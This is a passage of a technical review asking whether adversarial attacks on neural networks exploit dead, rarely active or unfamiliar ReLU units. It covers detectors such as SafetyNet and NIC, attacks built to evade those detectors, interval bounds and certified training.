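This is possible because the share of units active on an average input equals the activation rate of an average unit, however the activity is distributed among the units. If all 5,632 units were active equally often, each would be active about 5,400 times in a million-token step, and none would be dead. If the same 29 units were active on every token and the rest never were, 99.5% would be dead. In the model with 30% dead units, the remaining units were active on about 0.7% of tokens on average.

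The six-layer model had both kinds of layer. On an average token, 4.1% of first-layer units and 3.0% of last-layer units were active, but over a batch, 13.3% of first-layer units and 95.6% of last-layer units were active at least once. The first-layer units that were used were therefore active on about 31% of tokens on average, compared with about 3% for those in the last layer. In the fifth layer, the median unit among those active in a 512-token sequence was active on only two or three tokens.

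Rarely active units are therefore normal in the later layers of such a model, and ordinary text constantly activates some of them. If an attack also activates some, that is weak evidence for any form of the hypothesis unless clean inputs activate clearly fewer.

The number of active units also varies a lot between inputs. Cetin and colleagues found that within a layer, the token that activated the most units often activated more than ten times the average number. Informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most units, and fragments of web addresses activated the fewest. The first few tokens of a sequence also activated far more units than later ones. More units could therefore look dead in a sample of mostly predictable text than in a varied sample of the same size.

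### Thresholds in networks without exact zeros

Cetin and colleagues also trained a version with SiLU, another name for Swish, in place of ReLU. All 5,632 units in each layer had non-zero outputs, so none were dead in the strict sense. Any other count of inactive units depends on how close to zero an output must be to count as inactive.

Whether a unit counts as inactive can depend on whether researchers apply the threshold to its gate or its output. If the gate value is −0.03 and the unit's other weighted sum is 20, the output is −0.6. With a threshold of 0.05 on the absolute value, this unit is inactive when measured at the gate but active when measured at the output.

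Some indirect evidence suggests that many of the small values are unnecessary. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* describes work by Mirzadeh and colleagues (2023), who replaced GELU or SiLU with ReLU in trained language models. After brief further training, the models were highly sparse and had lost little performance. However, the further training changed the weights, and sparsity on each token does not determine how many units are dead.

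### Measured shares

The "data" column gives the sample behind each count, and all the language-model figures are for feed-forward layers.

| Network | Data | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 128 units per layer, fourth layer (Ito and colleagues) | Attacker's queries | Dead, no switching point found | 1.6% |
| Same layer | Attacker's queries | Persistent, no switching point found | 1.6% |
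| Network with 8 units per layer, fourth layer (*Navigating the Deep*) | Region the attacker can query | Always off | 12.5% (1 of 8) |
| Six-layer ReLU language model, first layer (*Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*) | 8,192 tokens | Zero on every token | 86.7% |
| Same model, last layer | 8,192 tokens | Zero on every token | 4.4% |
| Same model, all layers | 8,192 tokens | Zero on every token | 30% |
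| Sparse gated ReLU language model, 1.5 billion parameters (Cetin and colleagues) | 1,048,576 tokens | Zero on every token | Over 30% |
| Same model, dead units revived during training | 1,048,576 tokens | Zero on every token | Almost none |
| Gated SiLU language model of the same size | Web text | Exactly zero | None |

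## The hypothesis that attacks reach activations training never controlled

All three forms of the hypothesis assume that training does not constrain a network's behaviour away from the training data, so a network can be accurate on ordinary images and still make serious errors on an image very close to one of them. *SafetyNet* (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) uses this idea to explain adversarial examples and to detect them.

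Lu and colleagues' Hypothesis 1 is that attacks "work by producing different patterns of activation in late stage ReLUs" (those close to the output) than natural images do. They argue that the softmax, the final step that turns the last layer's scores into class probabilities, is reliable only for familiar patterns. If they are right, a detector that uses these patterns should recognise adversarial images, including those from attacks it was not trained on. The hypothesis would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, provided that images with unfamiliar patterns in one network tend to have them in others too.

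### Large outputs where there is no data

A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, or cells, each with a single activation pattern. Lu and colleagues define a "p-domain" of a unit as a group of cells where the unit's output is large, although it is small elsewhere. A p-domain must also contain few or no training examples, and natural images must be very unlikely to fall in it.

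They show that ReLUs can create such a region with a "bar function". In one dimension, with centre s and half-width w, it is

φ(x) = [R(x − s + w) − 2R(x − s) + R(x − s − w)] / w

where R is the ReLU. With s = 0.5 and w = 0.1, the three ReLUs switch on at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6:

| x | R(x − 0.4) | R(x − 0.5) | R(x − 0.6) | φ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.43 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
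| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

The function φ is zero except for a peak between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose that no training example falls in that range, and that the score for some wrong class includes the term 20φ. This term is zero on every training example, but an attacker who moves an input from 0.38 to 0.43, where φ is 0.3, adds 20 × 0.3 = 6 to the wrong class's score.

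The training data cannot correct this. Call the outgoing weights of the three ReLUs a, b and c, and suppose their combined contribution should be zero on all the data. Examples below 0.4 put no constraint on the weights, because all three ReLUs are off. Examples above 0.6 impose two conditions:

a + b + c = 0

0.4a + 0.5b + 0.6c = 0

Any multiple of (1, −2, 1) satisfies both. The size of the multiple sets the height of the peak, and the training loss is the same for every height.

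For an input with n coordinates, the construction adds the n bar functions, subtracts n − 1 and applies another ReLU. With two coordinates, bar values of 0.7 and 0.8 give 0.5, while values of 1 and 0 give 0, so the output is positive only when every coordinate is near the centre of its bar. This region becomes tiny as coordinates are added. With ten coordinates between 0 and 1 and a half-width of 0.1, it fills about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the input space.

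### Why such regions might persist near real images

Lu and colleagues note that deep networks have enough capacity to fit even randomly labelled images. They expect the number of cells to grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, which would leave nearly all cells without a training example. Weight decay pushes outputs in those cells towards zero, but they argue that it is too weak to get them there. They attribute the large values to overshoot, which happens when training steps are too big in some directions. Overshoot can also kill units, but here it leaves a large output that no training example corrects. A deep unit's output depends on the product of many weights, so moderately large weights in several layers can combine into a very large value.

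These regions would not reduce test accuracy, because test images come from the same source as training images and almost never land in them. But an attacker can search for them. Lu and colleagues argue that weight decay keeps the gradient from changing much between neighbouring cells, so the gradient at a real image is still useful a few cells away. They also expect cells to be small, so a short path into a p-domain would cross many cell boundaries and switch many ReLUs, which would explain the unusual patterns.

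The argument has gaps. In the one-dimensional example, weight decay would eventually flatten the peak, since nothing in the data maintains it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, the height would halve about every 14,000 steps. Overshoot therefore has to create peaks late in training, or faster than weight decay removes them. The bar function is also a poor model of a region that an attacker can find, because it is flat outside the peak. At x = 0.38 its gradient is zero, so an attacker can't use it to detect the nearby peak. The construction proves that a ReLU network can contain p-domains, but not that training produces them or that they lie close to most images. Lu and colleagues offer p-domains as one possible explanation, and their experiments test the detector, not whether trained networks contain such regions.

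### Which form of the hypothesis the argument supports

If the training points in the one-dimensional example are spread evenly outside the gap, each of the three ReLUs is on for half of them, so none is dead or even rarely active. The three are either all off or all on at every training point, but at 0.43 the first is on and the other two are off. Only this combination is new, so the example directly supports the unfamiliar-pattern form of the hypothesis.

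A p-domain can also involve a dead unit. If a unit in the next layer computes φ and applies a ReLU, its output is zero on all the training data and positive only in the gap. An attack that enters the gap then activates a dead unit, as in the dead-unit form of the hypothesis. But the definition of a p-domain only requires the unit's output to be small outside the gap, so it could also be an ordinary unit whose output becomes exceptionally large inside it. Lu and colleagues speculate that pruning "neurons, paths or activation patterns" untouched by training data might help, and this proposal covers both forms.

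### A detector for unusual patterns

The detector reads a late layer of the classifier and reduces each unit's output to a coarse code. One threshold gives a binary code, and three give a code with four levels. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of examples, then compares the new image's code c with stored codes cᵢ from clean and adversarial images:

f(c) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−‖c − cᵢ‖² / 2σ²) + b

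yᵢ marks a stored code as clean or adversarial, αᵢ and b are learned, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For binary codes, the squared distance is the number of units that differ. With σ = 3, a stored code that differs in 9 units has a similarity of 0.61, and one that differs in 90 has 0.007.

Lu and colleagues tested this on a 32-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a VGG19 network for ImageNet. The detector did about as well on attacks in its training data as Metzen and colleagues' earlier detector, a small neural network that reads the exact activations. The coarse codes therefore keep most of the detectable difference. The new detector was more reliable on attacks outside the training data. In a separate application to photographs paired with depth maps, it flagged 81–89% of adversarial examples, but also 12–17% of unaltered ones.

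A harder test uses an attack that tries to fool the classifier and the detector together. The table gives the share of attacked images that fooled both. The confidence check, an extra safeguard, rejects an image if the second most likely class is too close in likelihood to the first. It rejected 7% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 11% on ImageNet.

| Attack on classifier and detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with confidence check | ImageNet | ImageNet with confidence check |
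|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed (ℓ0) | 19.7% | 9.9% | 25.2% | 23.2% |
| Small Euclidean length (ℓ2) | 18.7% | 7.3% | 26.4% | 15.1% |
| One step | 6.9% | 3.4% | 13.0% | 8.3% |
| DeepFool | 22.0% | 8.3% | 45.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepFool, new label outside the original top five | – | – | 30.1% | 15.5% |

For comparison, DeepFool got past the detector of Metzen and colleagues with 96% of images on CIFAR-10 and all of them on ImageNet. However, some of the new detector's advantage may come from making the attacker's search harder. Its thresholds provide no gradient, and the exponential provides almost none when codes are far apart. In the depth-map tests, Lu and colleagues had to attack a smoothed version of the detector, which they acknowledge can differ significantly from the real one. An attack may therefore have failed only because the search missed an image that would have worked.

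The DeepFool results also limit Hypothesis 1. This attack treats the classifier as linear around the current image, steps to the nearest class boundary and repeats until the label changes, so it stops just past the boundary. Lu and colleagues say that DeepFool can produce undetected examples more easily when there are more classes, probably because the attack can exploit local classification errors without causing strange ReLU activations. They found that confident errors came with more abnormal patterns and were easier to detect. So at least some adversarial examples do not seem to need an unusual late-layer pattern. The confidence check catches nearly all the ImageNet DeepFool examples, but it uses only the final probabilities, so its success is not evidence about activation patterns.

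### Which units fire and how strongly

An attack can change which units are active, or keep the same units active but change the strength of their outputs. *NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) treats these as two separate channels. It calls the first "provenance", meaning how the active units in one layer lead to the active units in the next.

In their illustration, class A images activate units 1, 2 and 3 in one layer and then units 6 and 7 in the next. Class B images activate units 2, 3 and 4, then 7 and 8. An adversarial image of class A activates 1, 2 and 3 but then 7 and 8, and the network outputs B. Clean images activate all of these units and produce each layer's pattern, but they don't produce these two patterns in sequence. The example therefore extends the unfamiliar-pattern form of the hypothesis across two layers.

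If an attack works only by changing how strongly units activate, all three forms of the hypothesis are wrong about it, because it activates no dead or class-rare unit and produces no new on–off pattern. Such an attack could still exploit something that training failed to control, such as an output far above its usual range.

Ma and colleagues built a check for each channel using only clean images. On CIFAR-10, the value check alone detected 100% of one-step attacks, compared with 52% for the provenance check alone. For a version of the attack that repeats small steps, a close relative of PGD, the rates were 100% and 64%. The provenance check did better against an attack that changes only a few pixels, detecting at least 98%, compared with 63–68% for the value check. Ma and colleagues explain that attacks with a limit per pixel make small changes to many pixels, which shifts activation values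 in the first layers, where most units are on anyway. Large changes to a few pixels are more likely to switch different units on.

This suggests that switching units on is not the main effect of the most common kind of attack, but the two checks do not separate the channels cleanly. The value check uses a layer's full activations, which also show which units are at zero. The provenance check does not record which units are on. A layer can have hundreds of thousands of units, too many to model directly, so Ma and colleagues train a small classifier on each layer and check whether the predictions from neighbouring layers form a normal pair. A change from bat to bird between layers may be normal, while a change from dog to bird is suspicious. An alarm therefore shows that the predicted class changed in an unusual way between layers, which could happen with or without newly active units.

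Using both checks, the detector caught about 90% or more of the examples from each of 11 kinds of attack. It wrongly flagged up to about 4% of clean images on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 7–16% on ImageNet.

### Why detection does not establish the cause

A detector works if clean and adversarial images differ in any consistent way, whether or not that difference causes the error. Several detection studies show only that such a difference exists. *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology* (2017) uses differences in the connections that an image activates "regardless of the origin of these differences". *Dual Graphs of Polyhedral Decompositions for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) separated adversarial from ordinary images with over 90% accuracy by choosing informative units and taking a vote of their on–off states. Single units were informative, which contradicts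 a strict unfamiliar-pattern account, in which only combinations of otherwise normal units would differ. However, an informative unit need not be rarely active on clean images.

Goibert, Ricatte and Dohmatob (2022), in *An Adversarial Robustness Perspective on the Topology of Neural Networks*, go further and conclude that "under-optimised" connections between units, whose weights grew little in size during training, are a source of vulnerability. They found that the pattern of signals through these connections differs between clean and adversarial images. But a detector that uses only these connections could distinguish the two even if the signals through all the other connections changed just as much. Removing the connections would better test whether they cause vulnerability, but Goibert and colleagues left the link between pruning and robustness to future work.

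In some *SafetyNet* results, unusual activation patterns appear even when the classifier makes no error. When the one-step attack targeted both the classifier and the detector on CIFAR-10, the classifier still labelled 75% of the altered images correctly. The detector, which looks for unusual patterns, flagged 56% of these images and 72% of the misclassified ones, according to figures in Lu and colleagues' supplement.

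Ordinary image processing can have the same effect. In the depth-map application, Lu and colleagues shrank images and enlarged them again, which lowers their quality. The classifier labeled 75% of these images correctly, and the detector on the same layer as before flagged 61%, so at least 36% had both the right label and a suspicious pattern.

Adversarial MNIST digits can differ measurably from clean ones, but attacks can succeed without that difference. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined a detector based on principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of standard patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the data. Adversarial digits used the last of these patterns much more than clean digits did, because attacks often changed pixels at the image's border. The top two rows are entirely blank in 99.9% of clean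 digits. This resembles the dead-unit form of the hypothesis at the level of pixels, since the attack activates inputs that clean data almost never uses. Yet Carlini and Wagner could still fool the network without changing how much an image used the last patterns, and on CIFAR-10 they found no detectable difference of this kind.

Attackers can also make late-layer activations look natural. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) altered a source image until its activations in a chosen layer were close to those of a guide image from a different class. No pixel value could change by more than 10 on the 0–255 scale. In a test that targeted a layer near the output, using 100 pairs of ImageNet photographs, the network gave the altered image the guide's class in 95% of cases. By two statistical measures, the altered images' activations were as typical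 as those of real images close to the guide.

This is strong evidence that an error does not require unfamiliar activations in a late layer. The altered images might still produce unusual patterns in earlier layers, which have to turn a picture of one thing into the activations of another. Sabour and colleagues also found that ordinary attacks, which aim only for a wrong label, produced less natural activations than their method did. Common attacks may therefore usually work as Hypothesis 1 describes, though an attack does not have to.

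In ordinary attacks, the altered image's activations differ more from the original's in deeper layers. Sabour and colleagues divided the number of units active for both images by the number active for either. This share was 94% in the first convolutional layer, 85% in the third, 70% in the fifth and 39% in a late layer. A low share does not show that the new pattern is unfamiliar, because two clean photographs of different objects may also share few active units. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that activations in the last convolutional layer moved away from those of the true class and towards those of the attacker's target class. The class-rare form of the hypothesis also predicts this, but a shift in such a late layer is weak evidence, for the reason given earlier.

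The same method worked on networks with random weights. At the limit of 10, it reduced the image's distance from the guide in the late layer to 12% of the original distance, both in the trained network and in one with random perpendicular weight vectors. With ordinary random weights, it reduced the distance to 26%. An attacker can therefore move activations a long way even in an untrained network, which counts against the idea that the attacks depend on something specific that training left behind, such as overshoot or dead units. However, a random network has no meaningful labels, so it can't be used to test whether the attack causes misclassification.

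A more direct approach is to prove that familiar activation patterns are safe. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022) proposes that verification software check predictions over all inputs with a given activation pattern, instead of over a small neighbourhood of each known image. If the software proves that every input with a certain pattern gets the correct label, then an adversarial example for that class must have a different pattern, which successful detection alone would not show.

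### Attackers who know about the detector

If an error requires unusual activation patterns, an attacker who avoids them should fail. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and evaded all of them, usually by adding the detector to the attack's objective. One of the ten, by Metzen and colleagues, reads internal activations, as does the detector of Lu and colleagues, which was not tested. Metzen and colleagues' detector recognised 99% of simple attacks on CIFAR-10. Against a stronger attack that did not try to evade it, the best version recognised 81% but wrongly rejected 28% of clean images. An attacker with knowledge of the detector could fool both it and the classifier with an average Euclidean change of 0.227, compared with 0.169 for the classifier alone, and both changes were too small to see.

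Hiding gradients has not been a lasting defence either. Ma and colleagues cite later work that got around it by approximating the missing gradients. They also tested their own detector against an informed attacker, who tried to keep the activations in every hidden layer close to those of the original image. The attack never succeeded when they limited how much weight it could give to success over keeping the change small. Without that limit it succeeded 97% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it needed larger changes, and many of the resulting images were no longer recognisable to people. The detector therefore made at least this attack harder.

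These failures show that attacks can succeed without producing the particular difference each broken detector relied on. They do not prove that unusual patterns play no role, because an image that passes one detector may still have a pattern that a better detector would recognise.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that there is a general obstacle to finding a better detector. Any detector that handles every change up to size ε, by either rejecting the altered image or labelling it correctly, can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2. If the detector rejects an image, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search will succeed because the clean original lies within this distance. The image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from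 the original, so its label must be correct.

The search is far too slow for practical use, but the result can be used to check whether a detector's claimed performance is plausible. For example, 90% robust accuracy with detection at a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 implies that a classifier can reach 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best known result at the time was about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied robustness far beyond that of the best classifiers. The same reasoning applies to activation patterns. If every adversarial example had an unfamiliar pattern, and a detector could reliably tell such patterns from those of clean images, the detector could be used to build a robust but very slow classifier.

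## When a small perturbation can switch a silent unit on

An attack can exploit a silent unit only if the allowed change to the image can lift the unit's pre-activation above zero. Once on, the unit must also affect later layers enough to matter. In the first layer, researchers can use simple arithmetic to check whether the allowed change can switch a unit on. In deeper layers, they have to rely on bounds, which are often loose.

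### The limit in the first layer

Suppose an attacker changes each pixel value by at most ε, and call the change to pixel j δⱼ. The pre-activation of a first-layer unit then changes by

w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ ≤ ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

The attacker reaches this limit by adding ε to every pixel with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every pixel with a negative weight. Xiao and colleagues use the same inequality to explain why adversarial training tends to produce many weights near zero. In a linear network, this training has the same effect as a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. It therefore reduces how far an attacker can raise a first-layer unit.

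Take a unit that is 0.5 below zero on some image. If it is a fully connected unit in a digit classifier, it has 784 weights, one per pixel. With an average absolute weight of 0.04 and a budget of 0.1, its pre-activation can rise by up to

0.1 × 784 × 0.04 ≈ 3.1

This raises the unit's pre-activation from −0.5 to about 2.6, so the unit switches on. A budget of 0.016 would be enough. The limit somewhat overstates the possible rise for real digits, because a black pixel cannot get any darker. Even on an entirely black image, though, the attacker could brighten the pixels with positive weights. If those weights make up half the total absolute weight, the rise is about 1.6, which still switches the unit on.

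Now suppose the unit is a filter in a colour-image classifier, covering a 3 × 3 patch in three colours. It has 27 weights. With an average absolute weight of 0.1 and a budget of 8/255, the most it can rise is

8/255 × 27 × 0.1 ≈ 0.085

The filter stays off, with a pre-activation of about −0.415, and the attacker would need a budget of about 47/255 to activate it. A filter has a separate pre-activation at each position in the image, so the 0.5 here is the gap between zero and the pre-activation closest to it.

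The weights in these examples are illustrative, and preprocessing can change the result. Many networks divide pixel values by their standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. This increases the filter's possible rise from 0.085 to 0.34, which is still too little to close a gap of 0.5. Batch normalisation can have a larger effect, because it divides each pre-activation by its typical spread over the data. If that spread is 0.1 and the learned scale is 1, the rise of 0.085 becomes 0.85, which is enough to close the gap.

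Random noise is much less effective than a deliberate change. If noise adds or subtracts 0.1 at random at each pixel, and all 784 weights have an absolute value of 0.04, the fully connected unit's pre-activation changes with a standard deviation of only 0.11. A rise of at least 0.5 would happen about four times in a million. The largest deliberate change is 28 (the square root of 784) times the standard deviation. For the 27-weight filter, the ratio is only about five.

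### Bounds for deeper layers

A deeper unit takes its inputs from other units, so its limit depends on how far an attacker can move all of them at once. Interval bound propagation (IBP) estimates this one layer at a time. It starts with the range of each pixel, from x − ε to x + ε. If the inputs to a unit range from lⱼ to uⱼ, then

upper bound = b + (sum of wⱼuⱼ over positive weights) + (sum of wⱼlⱼ over negative weights)

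lower bound = b + (sum of wⱼlⱼ over positive weights) + (sum of wⱼuⱼ over negative weights)

The ReLU replaces any negative bound with zero, and the resulting ranges are the inputs to the next layer. A unit is stably inactive if its upper bound before the ReLU is at or below zero, and stably active if its lower bound is at or above zero. If the bounds lie on either side of zero, verification software counts the unit as unstable.

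An unstable unit in this sense may still be impossible to activate, because IBP treats the inputs to a unit as if they could vary independently. In an example adapted from Xiao and colleagues, an input x between 0 and 1 feeds two units with pre-activations 2 + x and 2 − x. Their outputs range from 2 to 3 and from 1 to 2. A unit in the next layer adds the two outputs and has a bias of −4.5, so IBP gives it a range from −1.5 to 0.5 and counts it as unstable. But the two outputs always add up to 4, so the pre-activation is always −0.5 and no x in that range can switch the unit on.

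The ranges widen quickly with depth. *Certified Training* (2022) reports that most linear and convolutional layers multiply the width by 10 to 100, and that ReLUs offset only part of this growth unless the network was trained with IBP. Much of the width is error. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compared the IBP ranges of a network's outputs with the narrowest correct ranges, for very small changes to the input. The narrowest correct range was about 0.1% as wide as the IBP range in a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training at a budget of 2/255, and about 80% as wide in a network trained with IBP.

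Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) report in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that more than 95% of the units in a normally trained network are unstable, but this does not mean that an attacker could switch them all.

Sampling gives a lower bound on the number of units that a small perturbation can switch. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) added random noise to each image 50 times and counted the units that switched at least once. This may miss some units that can switch, since random noise is a weak way to move a unit. For networks trained to be provably robust, the count was very close to the number of unstable units according to IBP, which is an upper bound, so both figures are accurate there. On MNIST, adversarial training greatly reduced the share of units that switched, and training for provable robustness reduced it further.

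### Why attacks activate silent units only as a side effect

PGD gets no gradient through a silent unit, so it can switch one on only by accident. How likely this is depends on how closely the silent unit's weights match the direction of the attack. A one-step attack changes each pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, so the fully connected unit above rises by

ε · (w₁ · sign(g₁) + … + wₙ · sign(gₙ))

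where gⱼ is the gradient at pixel j. If all its weights have the same absolute value, the unit switches on when about 58% of them have the same sign as the gradient. If the signs were unrelated, this would be as rare as activation by random noise. But even a weak resemblance between the silent unit and the active units that drive the attack would be enough. A resemblance in the opposite direction would push the unit further below zero.

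Side effects should be larger in deeper layers, where an attack changes many of a unit's inputs at once. Consistent with this, Sabour and colleagues found that an attack left the set of active units nearly unchanged in the first layer but changed most of it in a late layer.

An attacker could also target silent units directly. A ReLU's output is flat below zero, but its pre-activation still varies with the input. For a first-layer unit, the gradient of the pre-activation with respect to the pixels is the unit's weights. The attacker could follow this gradient until the unit switches on, then return to raising the loss. Standard PGD does not do this, so its failure to find an adversarial example does not prove that the silent units are harmless.

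Exact verification covers this gap because it considers both states of every unstable unit. Each unstable unit can double the number of combinations, so exact verification is feasible only when there are few such units. Xiao and colleagues trained an MNIST network to have few unstable units and tested it at a perturbation budget of 0.1. The network withstood PGD on 95.13% of test images, and the verifier proved it robust on 94.33%. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples for at most 0.8% of images, whether or not they involved silent units. An ordinarily trained network has many more unstable units and could have more adversarial examples that PGD misses.

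### How much influence a dead unit keeps

A unit that switches on affects the next layer through its outgoing weights. While the unit is dead, only weight decay changes these weights. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the share left after 39,000 steps (about 100 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128) is

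(1 − 0.00005)^39,000 ≈ 0.14

The incoming weights shrink to 14% of their original size too. If the bias also decays, the pre-activation of a first-layer unit shrinks by the same factor on every image. The same perturbations still switch the unit on, but its output is only 14% as large. Because the outgoing weights have also shrunk to 14%, the unit's effect on the next layer falls to about 2% of its original size.

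Momentum speeds up this decay. Common software adds the decay term to the gradient before applying momentum, and a momentum of 0.9 multiplies the effect of a steady gradient by ten. Only a few billionths of the weight would remain after 39,000 steps.

A falling learning rate slows the decay. If the rate falls steadily from 0.1 to zero over the same number of steps, plain gradient descent leaves 38% of the weight instead of 14%. Units that die late keep the most weight. If a unit dies 10,000 steps before the end, when the rate is down to 0.001, it keeps at least 95% of its outgoing weight, even with momentum.

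Many training recipes do not apply decay to biases, so the effect of decay depends on the sign of the bias. If the fully connected unit above has a bias of −0.5 and a weighted sum of zero on some image, its pre-activation stays at −0.5 as its weights shrink. Once they have shrunk to 14%, the attacker can raise the pre-activation by only 0.45, which is no longer enough to switch the unit on. A unit with a weighted sum of −1 and a bias of +0.5 also starts at −0.5, but its pre-activation rises towards the bias as its weights shrink. After about 14,000 steps of plain gradient descent, it switches on without any attack, and training on the loss can adjust it again.

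Batch normalisation cancels the effect of decay in a dead unit's incoming weights, because it divides by a standard deviation that shrinks with them. The unit stays as easy to activate as before, and its output shrinks only if decay also applies to the learned scale and shift. If the next layer also has batch normalisation, the dead unit's influence depends on the size of its outgoing weight relative to those of live units. For example, if the live units' weights halve while the dead unit's weight falls to 14% of its original size, the dead unit keeps 28% of its relative influence.

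The dead-unit form of the hypothesis is therefore least plausible for units that died early in training with weight decay, and more plausible for units that died late or that respond to a few clean images. A unit that responds to one image in 10,000 would still be active about 500 times during those 39,000 steps, and each time the gradient can help maintain its weights.

### Inactive units as protection

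Researchers who train networks for provable robustness take a nearly opposite view of silent units. Lyu and colleagues argue that dead units make a network more robust because they "can block perturbations from the input". If a unit stays off for every allowed perturbation, its output stays at zero and none of those changes to the image can pass through it.

This kind of training, called certified training, minimises an upper bound on the loss over all allowed perturbations, or an approximation to it, usually using IBP. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, explain why it favours inactive units. If a unit's pre-activation can range from 0.2 to 0.8, the full width of 0.6 passes to the next layer. If it ranges from −0.3 to 0.3, half the width passes, and if it ranges from −0.8 to −0.2, none does. Pushing units below zero is therefore an easy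 way to tighten the bounds on the network's output.

Both papers call a unit dead if it is stably inactive around one image, even if other images activate it. Their figures, like those in the table below, are averages over images, so they do not show how many units are dead on a whole data set. The table gives results from *Certified Training* for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255. That paper introduces SABR, which applies IBP only to a small region around an adversarial example.

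| Training method | Off on the clean image | Provably off for all perturbations | Provably on for all perturbations | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 63.5% | 19.3% | 15.2% | 65.5% |
| SABR | 64.1% | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.7% |
| IBP | 73.8% | 73.2% | 25.6% | 1.2% |

All three networks have most of their units off on a clean image. Nearly all of those units provably stay off under attack with IBP training, compared with fewer than a third with PGD training, although loose bounds probably account for some of the difference. The two views of silent units are therefore compatible, since a unit far enough below zero blocks perturbations, while one just below zero may be open to attack. Unlike ordinary training, IBP training directly favors keeping silent units far below zero, because its loss depends on a unit's upper bound even when the unit is off on the clean image.

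However, fixing the state of more units does not necessarily make a network harder to attack. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty that is lowest when a unit's upper and lower bounds have the same sign, which favours units that are always on or always off. (*Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) uses a different penalty for the same purpose.) Xiao and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with and without their penalty. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, accuracy under PGD was almost identical (95.13% and 95.12%). On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the penalty reduced accuracy under PGD from 31.3% to 26.8%, and clean accuracy from 50.7% to 40.5%. The share of images proven robust rose from 7.1% to 20.3%, mainly because the verifier finished in time on more of them. If attacks on these networks depended mainly on switching units, the penalty should have made PGD less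 successful.

### The cost in capacity

Too many inactive units reduce a network's capacity to represent its data and block the gradients that training needs. Shi and colleagues tested IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Without batch normalisation, an average of 90.6% of units were stably inactive, clean accuracy was 42.6% and provably robust accuracy was 30.1%. With batch normalisation, the inactive share fell to 75.9%, and the two accuracies rose to 48.3% and 34.4%. Batch normalisation also helps training in other ways, but a penalty aimed specifically at balancing active and inactive units raised each accuracy by a little over one percentage point.

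Lyu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with a ramp that is nearly flat at both ends, so a unit can become insensitive to perturbations at a positive output as well as near zero. Under IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, their best version raised provably robust accuracy from 29.2% to 32.7% and clean accuracy from 41.6% to 44.7%. The protection therefore seems to come from the flat response, and having so many outputs at zero seems to be a drawback. Part of the gain may come from better gradients, because a ReLU that began training with a slight slope below zero, which gradually disappeared, reached 31.7% provably robust and 44.4% clean accuracy. But the same change made results much worse under a related training method, while the ramp improved them under both.

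The share of inactive units does not by itself determine how much accuracy a network loses. Mao, Balauca and Vechev found that 43% of units were active on a clean MNIST image after standard training. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, two newer certified training methods left fewer units active than IBP did, yet had higher clean and provably robust accuracy. At 0.3, the same methods left more units active than IBP and again had higher accuracy on both measures.

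Certified training still greatly reduces accuracy on harder tasks. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, trained a certified network to imitate an adversarially trained one with the same design. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its clean accuracy was 53.7%, against 73.6% for the network it imitated. The certified network was provably robust on 35.8% of images, whereas the verifier could not prove the other network robust on any of the ten images tried.

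Inactive units probably cause only part of this loss. Mao, Müller and colleagues show that tight interval bounds also restrict the signs of the weights. In a two-layer linear network with ten inputs and ten outputs, IBP is exact only if 19 of the 100 signs in the combined weight matrix determine all the others (assuming none of the weights is zero).

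## Whether adversarial images activate units that clean images rarely do

A small perturbation can activate some silent units, but attacks on trained classifiers may succeed without doing so. The most direct test is to count how often each unit is active on clean images and on adversarial versions of the same images. In such counts, attacks often activate channels that clean images of the same class rarely activate. However, many of these may be channels that clean images of the wrongly predicted class usually activate.

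### Counts for one class at a time

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (2021), Bai, Zeng and colleagues examined the penultimate layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, which has 512 channels and feeds directly into the class scores. For each image, they averaged each channel's outputs over its grid and counted the channel as active if its average was more than 1% of the largest channel average. They ran PGD for 20 steps on the test images of one class, then compared how many clean and adversarial images activated each channel.

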